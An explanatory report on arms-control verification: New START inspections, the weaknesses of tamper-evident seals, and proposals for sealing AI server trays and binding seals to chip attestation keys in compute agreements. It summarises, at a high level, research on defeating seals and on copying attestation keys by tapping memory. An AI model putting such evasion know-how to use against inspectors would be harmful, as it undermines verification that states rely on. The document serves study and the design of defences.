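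The Russians would have known for a day and a half that an inspection was coming, but not at which base. Each airport served only certain bases, so where the inspectors landed narrowed the list. Once the Russians learned which base it was, they had an hour, too little time to empty a silo and hide the missile. Inspectors could also go directly from one inspection to another, and the host learned the second base only as the first inspection was ending.

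A host could have spoiled a visit by moving most of its weapons elsewhere beforehand. If fewer than 50% of the chosen base's deployed land-based missiles were there, the team leader could choose another site or go home without using up one of the year's visits. The threshold was 30% for submarine missiles, since many submarines are always at sea, and 70% for bombers.

### Counting warheads under covers

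Under New START, escorts at a missile base told the inspectors how many warheads were on each deployed missile, and the inspectors then picked one missile to check against the declared number. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that inspectors under START I had confirmed only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type.

Inspecting one missile per visit was enough to make cheating risky. If a country had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and the other side used all ten Type One visits at missile bases and picked at random, it would have had a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of choosing at least one of those missiles within a year. The cheating country would have faced that risk every year.

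The annex sets out how the inspection of a silo proceeds:

1. The inspectors confirm that it is the silo they chose by comparing its position with the database. They use the host's satellite navigation receiver, which they have already tested at two known points and sealed in its case. A reading within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude counts as a match, a tolerance of about 370 m in latitude.
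2. From a spot that the escorts choose, normally no more than 50 m away, the inspectors watch the rim of the silo from the moment its door opens. They can check that vehicles coming and going carry no warheads.
3. The host's crew removes the nose section and prepares it out of the inspectors' sight, often in a separate room. The inspectors look over the room first to make sure there are no other warheads in it, then watch its exits or seal them.
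4. The crew puts a cover on each warhead and on any other object it wants to hide. Each inspector may look at the covered nose section for up to 15 minutes from a distance of no more than five metres, and counts the shapes.
5. The inspectors check the room and vehicles again for warheads that the crew might have taken off and left behind.

The warhead covers could be hard, soft or a mixture of the two. Inspectors could view soft covers and measure hard ones before the crew fitted them, because an oversized cover could hide a second warhead. Under START I, the United States raised this concern about Russia's covers for the SS-25 missile. According to US Defense Department records of the treaty, Russia agreed to extra measurements, closer visual checks and seals to show that the cover on the missile was fitted in the agreed way.

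The inspectors counted warheads without having to confirm that any of them was real. If the host had mounted an empty dummy, it would normally have counted as a warhead, which hurt only the host. The dispute could arise only when the host said that an object was not a warhead, and then the host had to prove it. One way was to measure neutrons, which plutonium gives off continuously. The escorts took a background reading at least 50 m away and calculated a threshold

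C = B + 4√B

where B is the average background count. Counts of this kind vary by roughly √B from chance alone, so an ordinary object would almost never exceed the threshold. With a background of 100, C is 140, and an object that averaged 140 or less passed as non-nuclear. The detector never had to measure a warhead, whose radiation could reveal something of its design. Measuring one without giving away the secret would require an information barrier, equipment that shows the inspector only an agreed result.

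### Checks on the inspectors' equipment

Each side worried that the other's inspectors might use their equipment to spy, so the annex lists what a team could bring. The list includes measuring tapes, compasses, ten flashlights, two pocket calculators and 100 tamper-proof seals. The host examined everything at the airport and could impound any item it thought had another use. Inspectors could not take personal electronic devices to the site. If they wanted a photograph of something they could not explain, they agreed on the angle with the escorts. One of the escorts then took the picture with the host's camera, and both sides signed the print.

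Neutron detectors needed more care because either side might rig one. Before first use, the side supplying the detectors gave the other an example of each model to study, and the other side could partly dismantle the detectors that arrived for inspections. Between visits, the detectors stayed in tamper-proof containers at the airport, in a room that representatives of both sides had to open together. The inspectors tested them again before use. If they found tampering with the containers, the rules allowed a replacement or a fresh examination, depending on who owned the equipment.

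If inspectors found a broken seal on the case of a satellite receiver, they noted it in the inspection report and continued the visit. The two governments could discuss such matters in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a standing body of representatives from both countries. Neither the commission nor the inspectors could order the host to do anything.

Type Two inspectors also used seals to avoid opening aircraft. The United States kept some bombers in long-term storage at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona and closed them up against the weather. Russian inspectors could check that the seals on every weapons bay were intact and select three bombers for further inspection. If a seal was damaged, they could look inside that bay and put on a new seal.

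### The dispute over converted weapons

The best-known dispute over New START concerned weapons that the United States had converted and stopped counting. A country could convert a submarine tube so that it could no longer launch missiles, or a bomber so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and then exclude it from some of the treaty's limits. The country first had to exhibit a converted example and point out the features that marked the change, so that inspectors could look for them on later visits.

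When the limits took effect in 2018, both countries announced that they had met them, but Russia rejected the American figures. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports Russia's complaint that the United States had improperly excluded 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52H bombers, leaving it 101 over the limit. Russia's total also included four silos that the United States classed as training launchers. Russia argued that it could not confirm that the launchers and bombers had been permanently converted, while the United States maintained that the conversions met the treaty's terms.

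Inspectors could agree on what they saw in a launch tube but disagree about whether it counted as converted, because that depended on how easily the owner could reverse the work. The two sides never resolved this. Inspections of disabled AI chips could have the same problem if the owner had the tools to restore them.

### What depended on mutual exposure

This system worked largely because each side both hosted and carried out inspections. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* quotes Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, on the deterrent effect of each side knowing that the other could uncover discrepancies between its reports and the facts. Reciprocity also shaped the rules, because an American negotiator who demanded a closer look at Russian warheads would have had to offer the Russians the same look at American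 ones. Both governments therefore had a reason to ask for no more than they needed.

This bargain produced the equal quotas, the escorts' wide discretion and the host's right to cover its warheads. It also carried an informal penalty, since if one side obstructed a visit, the other could do the same. Inspectors were bound to secrecy, and neither government could publish what they learned without the other's consent.

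Other parts of the arrangement, such as freezing movement within an hour, showing an identifier or letting an inspector choose an item at random, work even if the host never inspects anyone itself. The IAEA's inspections are one-way, and it depends on its board and the Security Council to respond to refusals. Two governments that agreed to inspect each other's data centres could copy the bargain between Washington and Moscow, but a regulator inspecting a company would have to rely on the law.

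### Suspension and expiry

The United States and Russia made 328 inspection visits under New START between 2011 and March 2020, when they paused inspections because of the pandemic. Inspections never resumed, but the two governments kept exchanging data and had sent each other more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023.

In August 2022, while the two sides were discussing a restart of inspections, Russia told the United States that it was temporarily closing its sites to inspectors. According to *FACTBOX* (2026), from the Russian state news agency TASS, Moscow blamed the sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine. It argued that bans on Russian aircraft, visa problems and blocked payments kept its inspectors from reaching American bases and gave the United States a one-sided advantage. Russia relied on a clause that let a country exempt sites in exceptional circumstances. According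 to the *New START ABA* analysis, such exemptions would be infrequent, with a natural disaster or an air base's part in a military operation as examples, but Russia applied the clause to every site open to inspection.

The United States declared Russia in violation in January 2023. The following month President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, which ended its data exchanges as well, though he promised to respect the limits. The United States withheld its own data and most notifications in response. Both countries continued to announce their missile launches in advance, because a separate 1988 agreement requires it.

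In the last figures both sides exchanged, for September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the cap, and the United States declared 1,420. After that, Washington had to estimate Russia's numbers. In a report released in January 2026, the State Department judged that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. Donald Trump nonetheless said the treaty was being "grossly violated", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Inspectors could have tested both claims, at least for the missiles they chose to inspect.

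New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its terms did not allow another extension. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. On the eve of expiry, Russia's foreign ministry announced that neither country was bound any longer. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. By August the United States had declined to keep the limits, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the Russian business daily Kommersant that the two governments were not discussing the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

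In November, Blinova (2026) reported for Sputnik, in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, that Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Agreeing on that need does not restore limits or inspections.

Washington and Moscow can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, much as they did in 1972, but not the warheads on a missile. American and Russian inspectors last checked each other's missiles in early 2020, and the number of warheads on them could now change quickly. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warned in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* that each country might load hundreds more warheads onto its missiles for fear that the other was doing so.

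## How much assurance does a tamper-evident seal give?

IAEA and New START inspectors both relied on seals to avoid opening everything they checked. This was justified only if the host could not open and restore a seal, or replace it with a copy, without the inspectors noticing.

Security researchers say a seal has been defeated when someone gets past it without the next inspector noticing. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, points out that cutting a seal off does not count, because the inspector will see that it is damaged or missing. Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that spent more than a decade looking for weaknesses in seals.

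### What a seal has to do

A seal has to record an opening, and the simplest designs do this by breaking. The damage must then stay visible until someone inspects the seal, which may be months later, and the host can try to repair or hide it in the meantime. A good seal therefore breaks easily and is very hard to repair.

A seal must also be hard to copy, since a host with a convincing duplicate could swap it for the original. Most IAEA designs are identified by a pattern that forms partly by chance, such as scratches or the positions of metal flakes in plastic. The agency records the pattern when the seal goes into use and later checks the seal against the record.

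Heat, radiation and ordinary work can damage a seal that nobody has tampered with. Smartt and Gastelum (2015), in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, a Current Survey*, warn that surfaces meant to reveal scratches and breaks may pick them up during normal operations at a nuclear plant. If 1% of the roughly 26,000 seals that the IAEA verifies each year showed damage for innocent reasons, the agency would have about 260 cases to investigate, or five a week, and in some of them it would have to measure the material again. Inspectors who saw that many innocent breaks might also stop taking the rare suspicious one seriously.

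Even a good seal depends on the person who checks it. Johnston argues that a seal's effectiveness depends critically on the procedures around it, from buying and storing seals to training inspectors and responding to signs of tampering. The IAEA classes a seal check as a yes-or-no test. Its statisticians often simplify their calculations by assuming that such tests are error-free, although a tired inspector in a badly lit storage hall will make mistakes.

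A seal also protects only the opening it fastens. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) requires inspectors to examine the container and the wire as well as the seal. For some containers, the agency uses a laser to map the cracks, pits and dents on the surface, then compares the map with an earlier one. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has tried wrapping the whole container in conductive fabric. When researchers cut a 30 cm sheet, its electrical resistance rose only from 5.29 to 5.42 ohms before the halves separated. Temperature also changes the resistance, so the system has to correct for it or risk false alarms.

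### How the main designs work

The IAEA has used the metal cap seal, a copper and brass device the size of a coin, since the 1960s. According to the IAEA, the inspector passes a wire around the item, threads it through the base of the seal and snaps on the cap. Anyone who opens the item should have to damage the wire or the cap. Before issuing a seal, staff scratch its inner surfaces, put solder on them and photograph the result. Nobody can see these marks while the seal is closed.

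The COBRA seal replaces the wire with a cable of many thin optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, according to the IAEA. When an inspector shines a light into the cable, the uncut fibres appear as a pattern of bright dots, which a camera records at installation and again at each check. A later version also has reflective metal particles scattered through its plastic body, which give it a second random pattern.

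An electronic seal can record when an opening took place. The electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) sends a pulse of laser light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second. If the loop opens, the unit stores the date, time and duration of the opening in encrypted memory, which inspectors can read on site or remotely. Operators may open and close the seal during normal work, and inspectors then compare its log with the work the operators declared. If somebody opens the unit's housing, it erases the secret keys it needs to authenticate its messages. A backup battery with a life of about ten years ensures it has power to do so.

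Brittle seals are harder to repair after tampering. *Current Research on Containment Technologies for Verification Activities* (Smartt, Krementz and Kuhn) describes a ceramic seal, 25 mm high, developed jointly by two US government laboratories, Sandia and Savannah River. Its body tends to shatter into fragments that are difficult to reassemble, and its coating glows under ultraviolet light to show where somebody has disturbed the surface. Conductive layers inside detect damage, and the seal authenticates its reports with a secret key that inspectors can load only once. The prototype did not monitor its own wire, so inspectors needed a separate instrument to check it. Researchers have also worked with the IAEA on a glass seal that relies on brittleness.

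The IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology Demonstrated* (2022) describes the agency's replacement for its metal cap seal. The new seal's aluminium and polycarbonate parts have unique patterns etched into them, and it needs no tools or batteries. Inspectors can check it on site: they photograph it with a special reader when fitting it, then compare new photographs on the next visit. The agency planned to expand its use from 2023 and eventually retire the copper and brass seals.

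The environment and the length of use rule out some seal designs. The IAEA seals underwater casks with bolts that contain randomly placed metal discs, which inspectors read with ultrasound. These bolts tolerate radiation and can last for decades. Adhesive seals are much less durable, and the agency uses them only for jobs of 24 hours or less. By that standard, a sticker across a server's case would be a poor long-term seal.

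### Checking in a laboratory or on site

Sandia researchers told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that a metal cap seal costs about a dollar in materials, a COBRA seal roughly $100 and an electronic seal a few thousand dollars. Checking the metal seal costs far more than making it. Its identifying marks are inside, so the inspector has to cut the wire, take the seal to Vienna and leave a new one in its place.

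Staff in Vienna open the seal, compare its marks with the photographs, and look and feel for signs of tampering. One of the Sandia researchers called this judgement relatively subjective and estimated that about two people do it. The IAEA verified more than 17,000 passive seals, the kind that need no power, in 2021. If nearly all of them went to Vienna, two people would each have handled almost 40 per working day, or one every 12 minutes.

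The delay is a bigger weakness. By the time staff in Vienna find that a seal is false, the inspector has put a fresh seal on a container whose contents may have changed, and gone home. An inspector who can check the seal on site can immediately ask the host for an explanation and arrange to measure the contents. The IAEA's new reader also automatically records who checked the seal, where and when. The IAEA was already developing fibre-optic seals in the 1970s because inspectors had to bring the metal ones back to be checked.

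A laboratory still has advantages over a field reader against a capable host. Its staff can take the seal apart and examine it out of the host's reach, with equipment too bulky to travel. A field reader has to go to the host's site, and the host may want to inspect the reader first or keep it there between visits. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, criticised the IAEA for leaving verification equipment unattended at inspected plants, often protected only by seals. An inspectorate could read every seal on site and send a random few to a laboratory.

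Sandia researchers have tried to make the field check depend less on judgement. Their seal contains coloured beads soaked in a chemical that darkens permanently in air, so damage shows as a stain, usually within a day. In an ageing study of 70 seals in 14 styles, five gave false signs of tampering after three days and about 20, more than a quarter, after 128 days (White, 2024, *Puck Passive Loop Seal*). White thought the plugs closing the seal were probably changing with age and proposed other materials for them.

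### The Los Alamos results

By 2006 Johnston's team had studied 244 seal designs, from simple mechanical devices to electronic ones, with prices that differed by a factor of 10,000. About 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards. The team found a way to defeat every design, in a median time of 43 seconds. Price was a poor guide to strength. The correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was only 0.10, and expensive electronic seals were not much better than cheap mechanical ones. Earlier studies had also found price to be a poor guide. Los Alamos researchers reported this for 79 passive designs in *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, and Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) reported it for a larger set in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*.

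According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the researchers offered to work with manufacturers and government agencies but would not freely share their methods. This was sensible, but outsiders have to take the timings largely on trust.

The 43 seconds is also one well-practised person's time, and it excludes the time needed to find a method and rehearse it. That preparation time would matter a good deal against a thief at a truck stop, but it gives little assurance against an owner-adversary, who can practise for months on seals of the same model. Johnston and Maerli estimate that a state can command a million to a billion times more people and money than an individual or a small group, and it can hire experts in covert entry, electronics and encryption. Such an opponent has the building to itself, so speed hardly matters compared with whether the inspector would notice anything afterwards.

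Johnston's team sometimes had to study seals in isolation, although he thought it more useful to assess a seal together with its user and procedures. In practice, a seal may be in view of a camera, in a room inspectors can visit at short notice. The results are therefore better evidence of how weak the seals were on their own than of how often a host could have opened an IAEA container unnoticed.

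The designs are also at least 20 years old. By 2011 the IAEA was replacing an earlier electronic seal with EOSS, which it considered more secure, and it has since begun to replace its metal cap seal. It is unclear how many of the safeguards seals in the Los Alamos sample were the IAEA's, because American officials also use "safeguards" for a country's protection of its own nuclear material. But the two kinds of seal overlap, since according to Johnston and Maerli the IAEA adopted the metal cap seal from American domestic use with only minor changes.

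There is little later evidence. The IAEA says an independent body looks for weaknesses in every sealing system the agency authorises, but its handbook does not give the findings. A Sandia review team worked with the designers of the ceramic seal. This probably improved the seal, but Sandia was also one of its developers. White's study measured how well a seal ages, and Johnston warns against confusing such endurance tests with attempts to defeat a seal. There seems to be no later public study that covers as many designs as the Los Alamos work. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much stronger today's seals are, so two governments planning to rely on them would have good reason to commission their own assessment first.

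### Better procedures and better seals

Johnston complained that people tend either to deny angrily that a seal can be defeated or to decide that seals are worthless, although few expect a lock or a safe to be perfect. In his experience, simple and inexpensive countermeasures almost always make a given seal much better at detecting tampering. Some change the seal, and others change only how inspectors use it, for instance by training them in what to look for on a particular model. But Johnston and colleagues found that users almost never made such changes. In *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, Johnston (2001) also judged that few seal designers seemed to have had disarmament, one of the most demanding uses, in mind.

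Using two different kinds of seal, as the IAEA may do on fuel casks, also helps against a skilled host. The agency deploys about 2,000 COBRA optical seals a year, typically together with mechanical metal cap seals. A host would then have to defeat both seals on a cask before the next visit.

Cameras also make the host's task harder, because anyone tampering with the seal has to approach the container and may be recorded. The IAEA links its electronic seals to cameras, so reviewers can use a seal's log to choose which hours of recording to watch. Johnston and Maerli objected in 2003 that the cameras are on the host's own walls, where the host has continuous and often unsupervised access to them, and called protecting cameras in such places a largely unsolved problem. The newest cameras that the IAEA described in 2016 had tamper-indicating housings and long-lasting batteries. The housings,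 and the digital signatures on the images, answer part of that objection.

Johnston preferred a different kind of seal, one that stores a secret when the inspector installs it and erases the secret if anyone opens the container. If the secret is still there at the next inspection, that is evidence that nobody has opened the container. A conventional seal has to store a sign of tampering until the inspector arrives, and an intruder may have months to remove it. With the seals that Johnston's team built, the intruder would instead have to restore information that he never knew.

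One prototype seal has a code that changes over time in a way that an intruder can't predict. When somebody opens the container, the seal displays the code for that moment and erases all future codes. Suppose an inspector seals a container in January and a host secretly opens it on 3 February. When the inspector returns in June, the seal cannot produce the June code. The prototype's parts cost less than $8, and the seal was fully reusable.

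This protection fails if an intruder can read the secret without erasing it. An attestation key has the same weakness, as the attacks on server processors showed. But a seal is easier to design in one respect, because the whole device can be built to protect one small secret, and the inspectorate can supply the device itself.

### When a second layer helps

Suppose that a skilled host can open a certain seal 100 times, and that the inspector's check of the seal misses 20 of the openings while a camera misses 10. It is tempting to multiply 20% by 10% and conclude that only 2% would escape both. That is correct only if the two fail independently, so that a host who has beaten the seal is no more likely to have beaten the camera. In general,

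P(both miss) = P(seal misses) × P(camera misses, given that the seal missed)

and the last term can be far above 10%. If eight of the camera's ten misses fall among the seal's 20, it is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. The host then escapes both in 8% of its attempts, four times as often as the simple multiplication suggested. A second seal of the same model may add almost nothing, because whoever can defeat one can probably defeat the other. The percentages below are invented to show the effect.

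| Layer added to a seal that misses 20% of openings | How often it misses an opening that the seal missed | How often both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that fails independently of the seal | 10% | 2% |
| Camera whose failures mostly coincide with the seal's | 40% | 8% |
| Second seal of the same model | 90% | 18% |

When the suspect owns the building, a seal and a camera can fail together for many reasons. The same team of experts can try to defeat both, and both may depend on the same power supply or on one careless inspector. An inspectorate can reduce this overlap by buying from different suppliers, having different people review each record, and sending camera images off site at once so that the suspect cannot alter them later.

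The same arithmetic applies when the second layer is a chip's attestation. A copied attestation key doesn't help anyone open and restore a mechanical seal, so the two kinds of evidence should fail for mostly different reasons. But if an electronic seal signed its reports with the chip's own attestation key, an owner who extracted that key could forge both the seal's reports and the chip's attestations.

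## What could be sealed in an AI server, and how would a seal be tied to its attestation key?

The owner has to reach the hardware to copy a chip's key or rewire a server. Inspectors could seal the hardware at several levels, from a single chip to a whole rack. The best place for a seal depends on how manufacturers build AI servers and how often technicians have to open them.

### Inside an AI rack

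NVIDIA's NVL72 is a rack (a cabinet of servers) that holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). Its basic unit is the accelerator package, a GPU joined to stacks of fast memory that hold the AI model while the chip runs it. The package sits on a circuit board with the electronics that regulate its power. The boards go into 18 trays, flat drawers that each hold four GPUs, two CPUs, the CPUs' memory, network cards and a plug-in module for managing the server.

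Nine more trays hold switches that connect the 72 GPUs so they can work almost as one machine. Slower network cables connect the racks, and a site with 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 of them. Power and cooling lines cross every boundary that an inspector might want to seal. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of adding rule-checking hardware to AI chips, reports that one recent NVIDIA GPU gives off up to 1,200 W. At that rate, the 72 in a rack would produce about 86 kW, as much as 40 household electric heaters. Liquid piped to a metal cold plate on each GPU carries the heat away.

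### Where a seal could go

| Seal on | Access it would show | What it would miss | What it would hinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU package | Probing or altering the chip and its memory | Changes to the CPU, network cards and cables | Cooling, and any check of the seal itself |
| Circuit board | Probes on the wiring around the chip | Changes elsewhere in the tray | Repair of single components |
| Tray | Anything added, removed or probed inside | Attacks through the ports, and changes outside the tray | Replacing memory, network cards or leaking pipes |
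| Rack | Swapped trays and changed links among the 72 GPUs | Attacks through the network, and changes to outside cables | Every repair in the rack |
| Cables between racks | New or moved connections | What travels through the permitted cables | Rearranging the network |

A seal around the chip package would give the closest protection. The manufacturer could fit it early in production, and an attacker would probably need a tool such as a focused ion beam, which cuts material at a microscopic scale, to alter the chip behind it. But the seal must also let the chip's heat escape. A seal between the chip and the cold plate must be very thin and conduct heat well, while one that also encloses the plate must let coolant pass through its wall.

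Protecting only the GPU would also leave the CPU exposed, and NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on the CPU. In one attack on Intel server processors, researchers tapped the memory connection to copy attestation keys, then ran GPU work outside the protected environment while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. This attack would have left a seal on the GPU package intact.

A seal on the tray's lid would have shown that somebody had opened the tray to reach the memory. It would also reveal an added circuit card, which matters because some plug-in cards can read a GPU's memory directly. Inspectors could fit such a seal to servers already in use, for instance by threading a fibre-optic loop through the lid and the chassis. They would also have to examine the vents and pipe openings, because a thin probe might pass through them without disturbing the loop.

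Sealing whole racks takes fewer seals than sealing trays, about 1,400 instead of 25,000 for 100,000 GPUs. But a rack has a larger surface to attack, and one undetected opening exposes 72 GPUs. Manufacturers already make strong cabinets for other purposes. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks, which keep radio emissions from leaking secrets, and for entrances that stop one person from following another inside. These measures protect a valuable AI model against outsiders, so the owner controls the doors. They would help against the owner only if inspectors had their own seals or cameras there.

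Seals on the cables between racks could also help enforce limits on the connections among groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart propose such limits, for example giving 128 GPUs fast links to one another and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could deliver text to users but would be too slow for the group to take an efficient part in a larger training run. Inspectors could count the cables, block the unused ports and seal both without seeing the owner's code. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin version of the rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts the traffic among all 72 GPUs, according to the trade publication VentureBeat. Encryption would not enforce these limits, however, because an encrypted link can still carry traffic for a forbidden training run.

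For servers already in use, the tray looks like the best part to seal first. A tray seal covers both the CPU and the GPUs, and one tray can be repaired without disturbing the seals on the other 17 in the rack. Sealing the cables would also be useful if the agreement limits how many chips may work together.

### Tying a seal to a key

An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened a particular tray, and a valid attestation is evidence that somebody used a particular key. A remote verifier can combine them only if an inspector has established that the key belongs to a chip in that tray. The inspector could do so as follows:

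1. The host's technician opens the tray, and the inspector compares its boards, cards and wiring with an approved example.
2. The technician disconnects the tray from every network, and the inspector starts it with software that both sides have checked. The GPU replies through the tray's CPU, so the host's own software could otherwise pass the challenge to a machine elsewhere that holds a copied key.
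3. The inspector sends each GPU and CPU a fresh random number, checks the signed replies and records the public keys.
4. The technician closes the tray. The inspector fits the seal, photographs its unique pattern and notes its number, the rack and the slot.
5. The inspector challenges the chips again, to confirm that the closed tray contains the ones that answered before.
6. Both sides sign a record of the keys, seal, images, position, date and people present. The inspectorate then adds the keys to the list that its remote verifiers use.

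For an NVIDIA GPU, the record should contain the public half of the permanent identity key, because a firmware update can change the attestation key. The verifier could then use each new attestation key's certificate to trace the key back to the sealed chip.

Afterwards, the verifier would accept a reply only if the key was on the list, its record was still valid and the last visit had found the seal intact. It could also require that visit to be recent, for example within the past 90 days. The list makes cheating more laborious. If the verifier accepted any key NVIDIA vouched for, an owner could copy one key and use it to answer for thousands of chips. With the list, the owner would have to open trays all over the site to get a separate key for every chip it wanted to impersonate.

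### Why the record runs only to the last visit

Suppose that an inspector seals a tray on 2 March and finds the seal intact on 1 June. On 10 July the verifier receives a valid reply from one of the tray's GPUs. The evidence that nobody has opened the tray runs only to 1 June, so the July reply is provisional. If the next visit, on 1 September, finds the seal intact, the inspector can accept the July reply. If the seal is broken, every reply since 1 June is in doubt. An electronic seal with a reliable log could narrow that period, for example by recording that the tray first opened on 20 August.

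When the seal on a drum of uranium breaks, the IAEA can measure the drum again. If the seal on an AI server broke, inspectors could open the tray and look for altered wiring, but they could not learn by examining the chip whether somebody else now had its key. The identity key stays in the chip's fuses for life, so a new seal would not make it secret again. The inspectorate would have to remove the chip from its list of trusted chips, perhaps permanently.

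If 1% of 25,000 tray seals broke by accident in a year, 1,000 GPUs would therefore lose their trusted status even if nobody had touched them. One remedy would be for inspectors to examine each tray, load a second key into a small security device inside it, and replace that key whenever the seal breaks. This would work only if the device signed evidence about the GPUs that it could check for itself, and if nobody could copy the old key to imitate the device. It would also require new equipment in the owner's servers.

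### Which gaps a seal would narrow

Seals are most useful against key copying, because the known physical attacks on server processors require opening the machine. But a tray seal gives no evidence of what happened before an inspector fitted it. An owner who had already copied the key could pass every later check, so inspectors also need a chain of custody from the factory. Nor does a seal protect against a manufacturer that kept a copy of the key.

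If inspectors had compared the tray with an approved example, an intact seal would also be evidence that nobody had since changed its wiring. But the inspectors could not see a circuit hidden inside the chip, which an owner might get a cooperative manufacturer to add.

Location is harder to verify, because an owner could move a whole tray with its seal intact. To prevent this, the inspector could run the seal's wire through both the tray and the rack's frame, so that nobody could remove the tray without cutting the wire. The seal would still show the tray's position only on the day of a visit. Timed replies could cover the days between, and a seal would make them more reliable by protecting the key that signs them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software-based timing as possible in the near term, but says versions built into hardware with strong tamper resistance still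 need research.

Seals do nothing about chips that the owner never declared. They also do little about unreported work, because an owner can switch off the confidential mode and run a forbidden job without opening the tray. Nor can a seal fix a flaw in the chip's software. Researchers sometimes find weaknesses in confidential computing that can be exploited without physical access, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. An owner could exploit one through a network port and copy the key without disturbing the seal.

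For such reasons, some designers would rather not depend on the chip at all. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes recording the traffic between servers with network taps and later rerunning a random sample of the work. He considers seals and signing keys useful layers but would not rely on them alone, and he doubts that full protection against tampering by a highly capable opponent will come soon. But he argues that a government trying to hide cheating has to get past every layer each time, since one discovery would expose it.

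His design still needs physical protection, and he would have guards or sensors continuously watch who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, and the cables of the taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* likewise requires its device to be on the only data route out of the building, and it leaves the physical monitoring to others. Cable seals could help with that monitoring, because a tap misses any data the owner sends around it on another cable.

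### Enclosures that erase their keys

With a passive seal, the verifier learns of an opening only at the next visit. A tamper-responding enclosure would reveal it sooner, applying the idea behind Johnston's reusable seals by erasing the signing key as soon as it detected the opening. If this worked, a valid signature would be evidence that the enclosure had stayed closed until signing.

Banks and other organisations have long protected their most valuable keys this way, in small devices called hardware security modules. The main example in Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* is the IBM 4758, the leading commercial device of the early 2000s. Its makers surrounded the circuitry with aluminium shielding, a mesh of fine conductors and a solid filling. Drilling or cutting through the mesh changes its electrical properties, and a battery-powered circuit detects the change and erases the keys. The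 4758 was the first commercial product to reach the highest level of tamper resistance in the US government standard FIPS 140-1.

The current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, also has four levels. Broadly, level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering, such as a broken seal. At level 3, the device must also erase its keys when somebody opens a cover. At level 4, it must detect break-in attempts from any direction. In 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counted only four devices on sale at level 4, from IBM and Private Machines.

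Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the makers disclose little about how their protection works. According to the same study, governments could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. That cost matters because an owner who wanted to misuse 5,000 GPUs might have to defeat 5,000 enclosures, or 1,250 if each held a four-GPU tray.

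*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a similar enclosure for AI chips, containing the GPU, its memory and a second processor that checks what the GPU does. If sensors detected tampering, the enclosure would erase the signing key and could also disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The tamper circuits would be separate from the checking processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely. This would matter to an owner who fears that a foreign government could switch off its chips.

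The main difference between an AI server and a bank's security module, which is a small card with modest power needs, is heat. Air cooling needs openings, which designers might fill with metal foam so that no straight path leads inside. With liquid cooling, coolant could circulate in a closed loop within the enclosure and pass its heat through the wall to a second loop outside. Either solution adds parts that may fail.

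The battery is another weak point, because the sensors have to work even when the server is off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest exploring physical unclonable functions, which derive a key from small manufacturing differences. Each time the device started, it would measure the enclosure's electrical properties and calculate the key from them. Drilling into the wall would change the measurements, so the device could no longer produce the key. This would need no battery. But the calculation may take seconds, too slow to catch some attacks on a running chip, and the key then passes through circuits where fine probes might read it. Designers would therefore probably combine the method with active sensors.

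If the seal only needs to provide evidence of tampering, erasing the key is enough, because the chip can then no longer pass attestation. Disabling the chip makes sense only if the agreement must also prevent the owner from using it afterwards. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025), speakers described experiments with two sizes of commercial detonator to find the smallest that would reliably destroy a GPU without harming nearby parts or people. Every false alarm would destroy an expensive chip, and few data centre operators would want explosives on site.

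### What a prototype could detect

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the protected checking hardware in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. There is little public evidence of progress. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof server enclosures as a research problem. TamperSec, a company developing enclosures for AI hardware, claims in a job advertisement by jonathan h that they prevent changes as small as a few nanometres, but the advertisement includes no test results.

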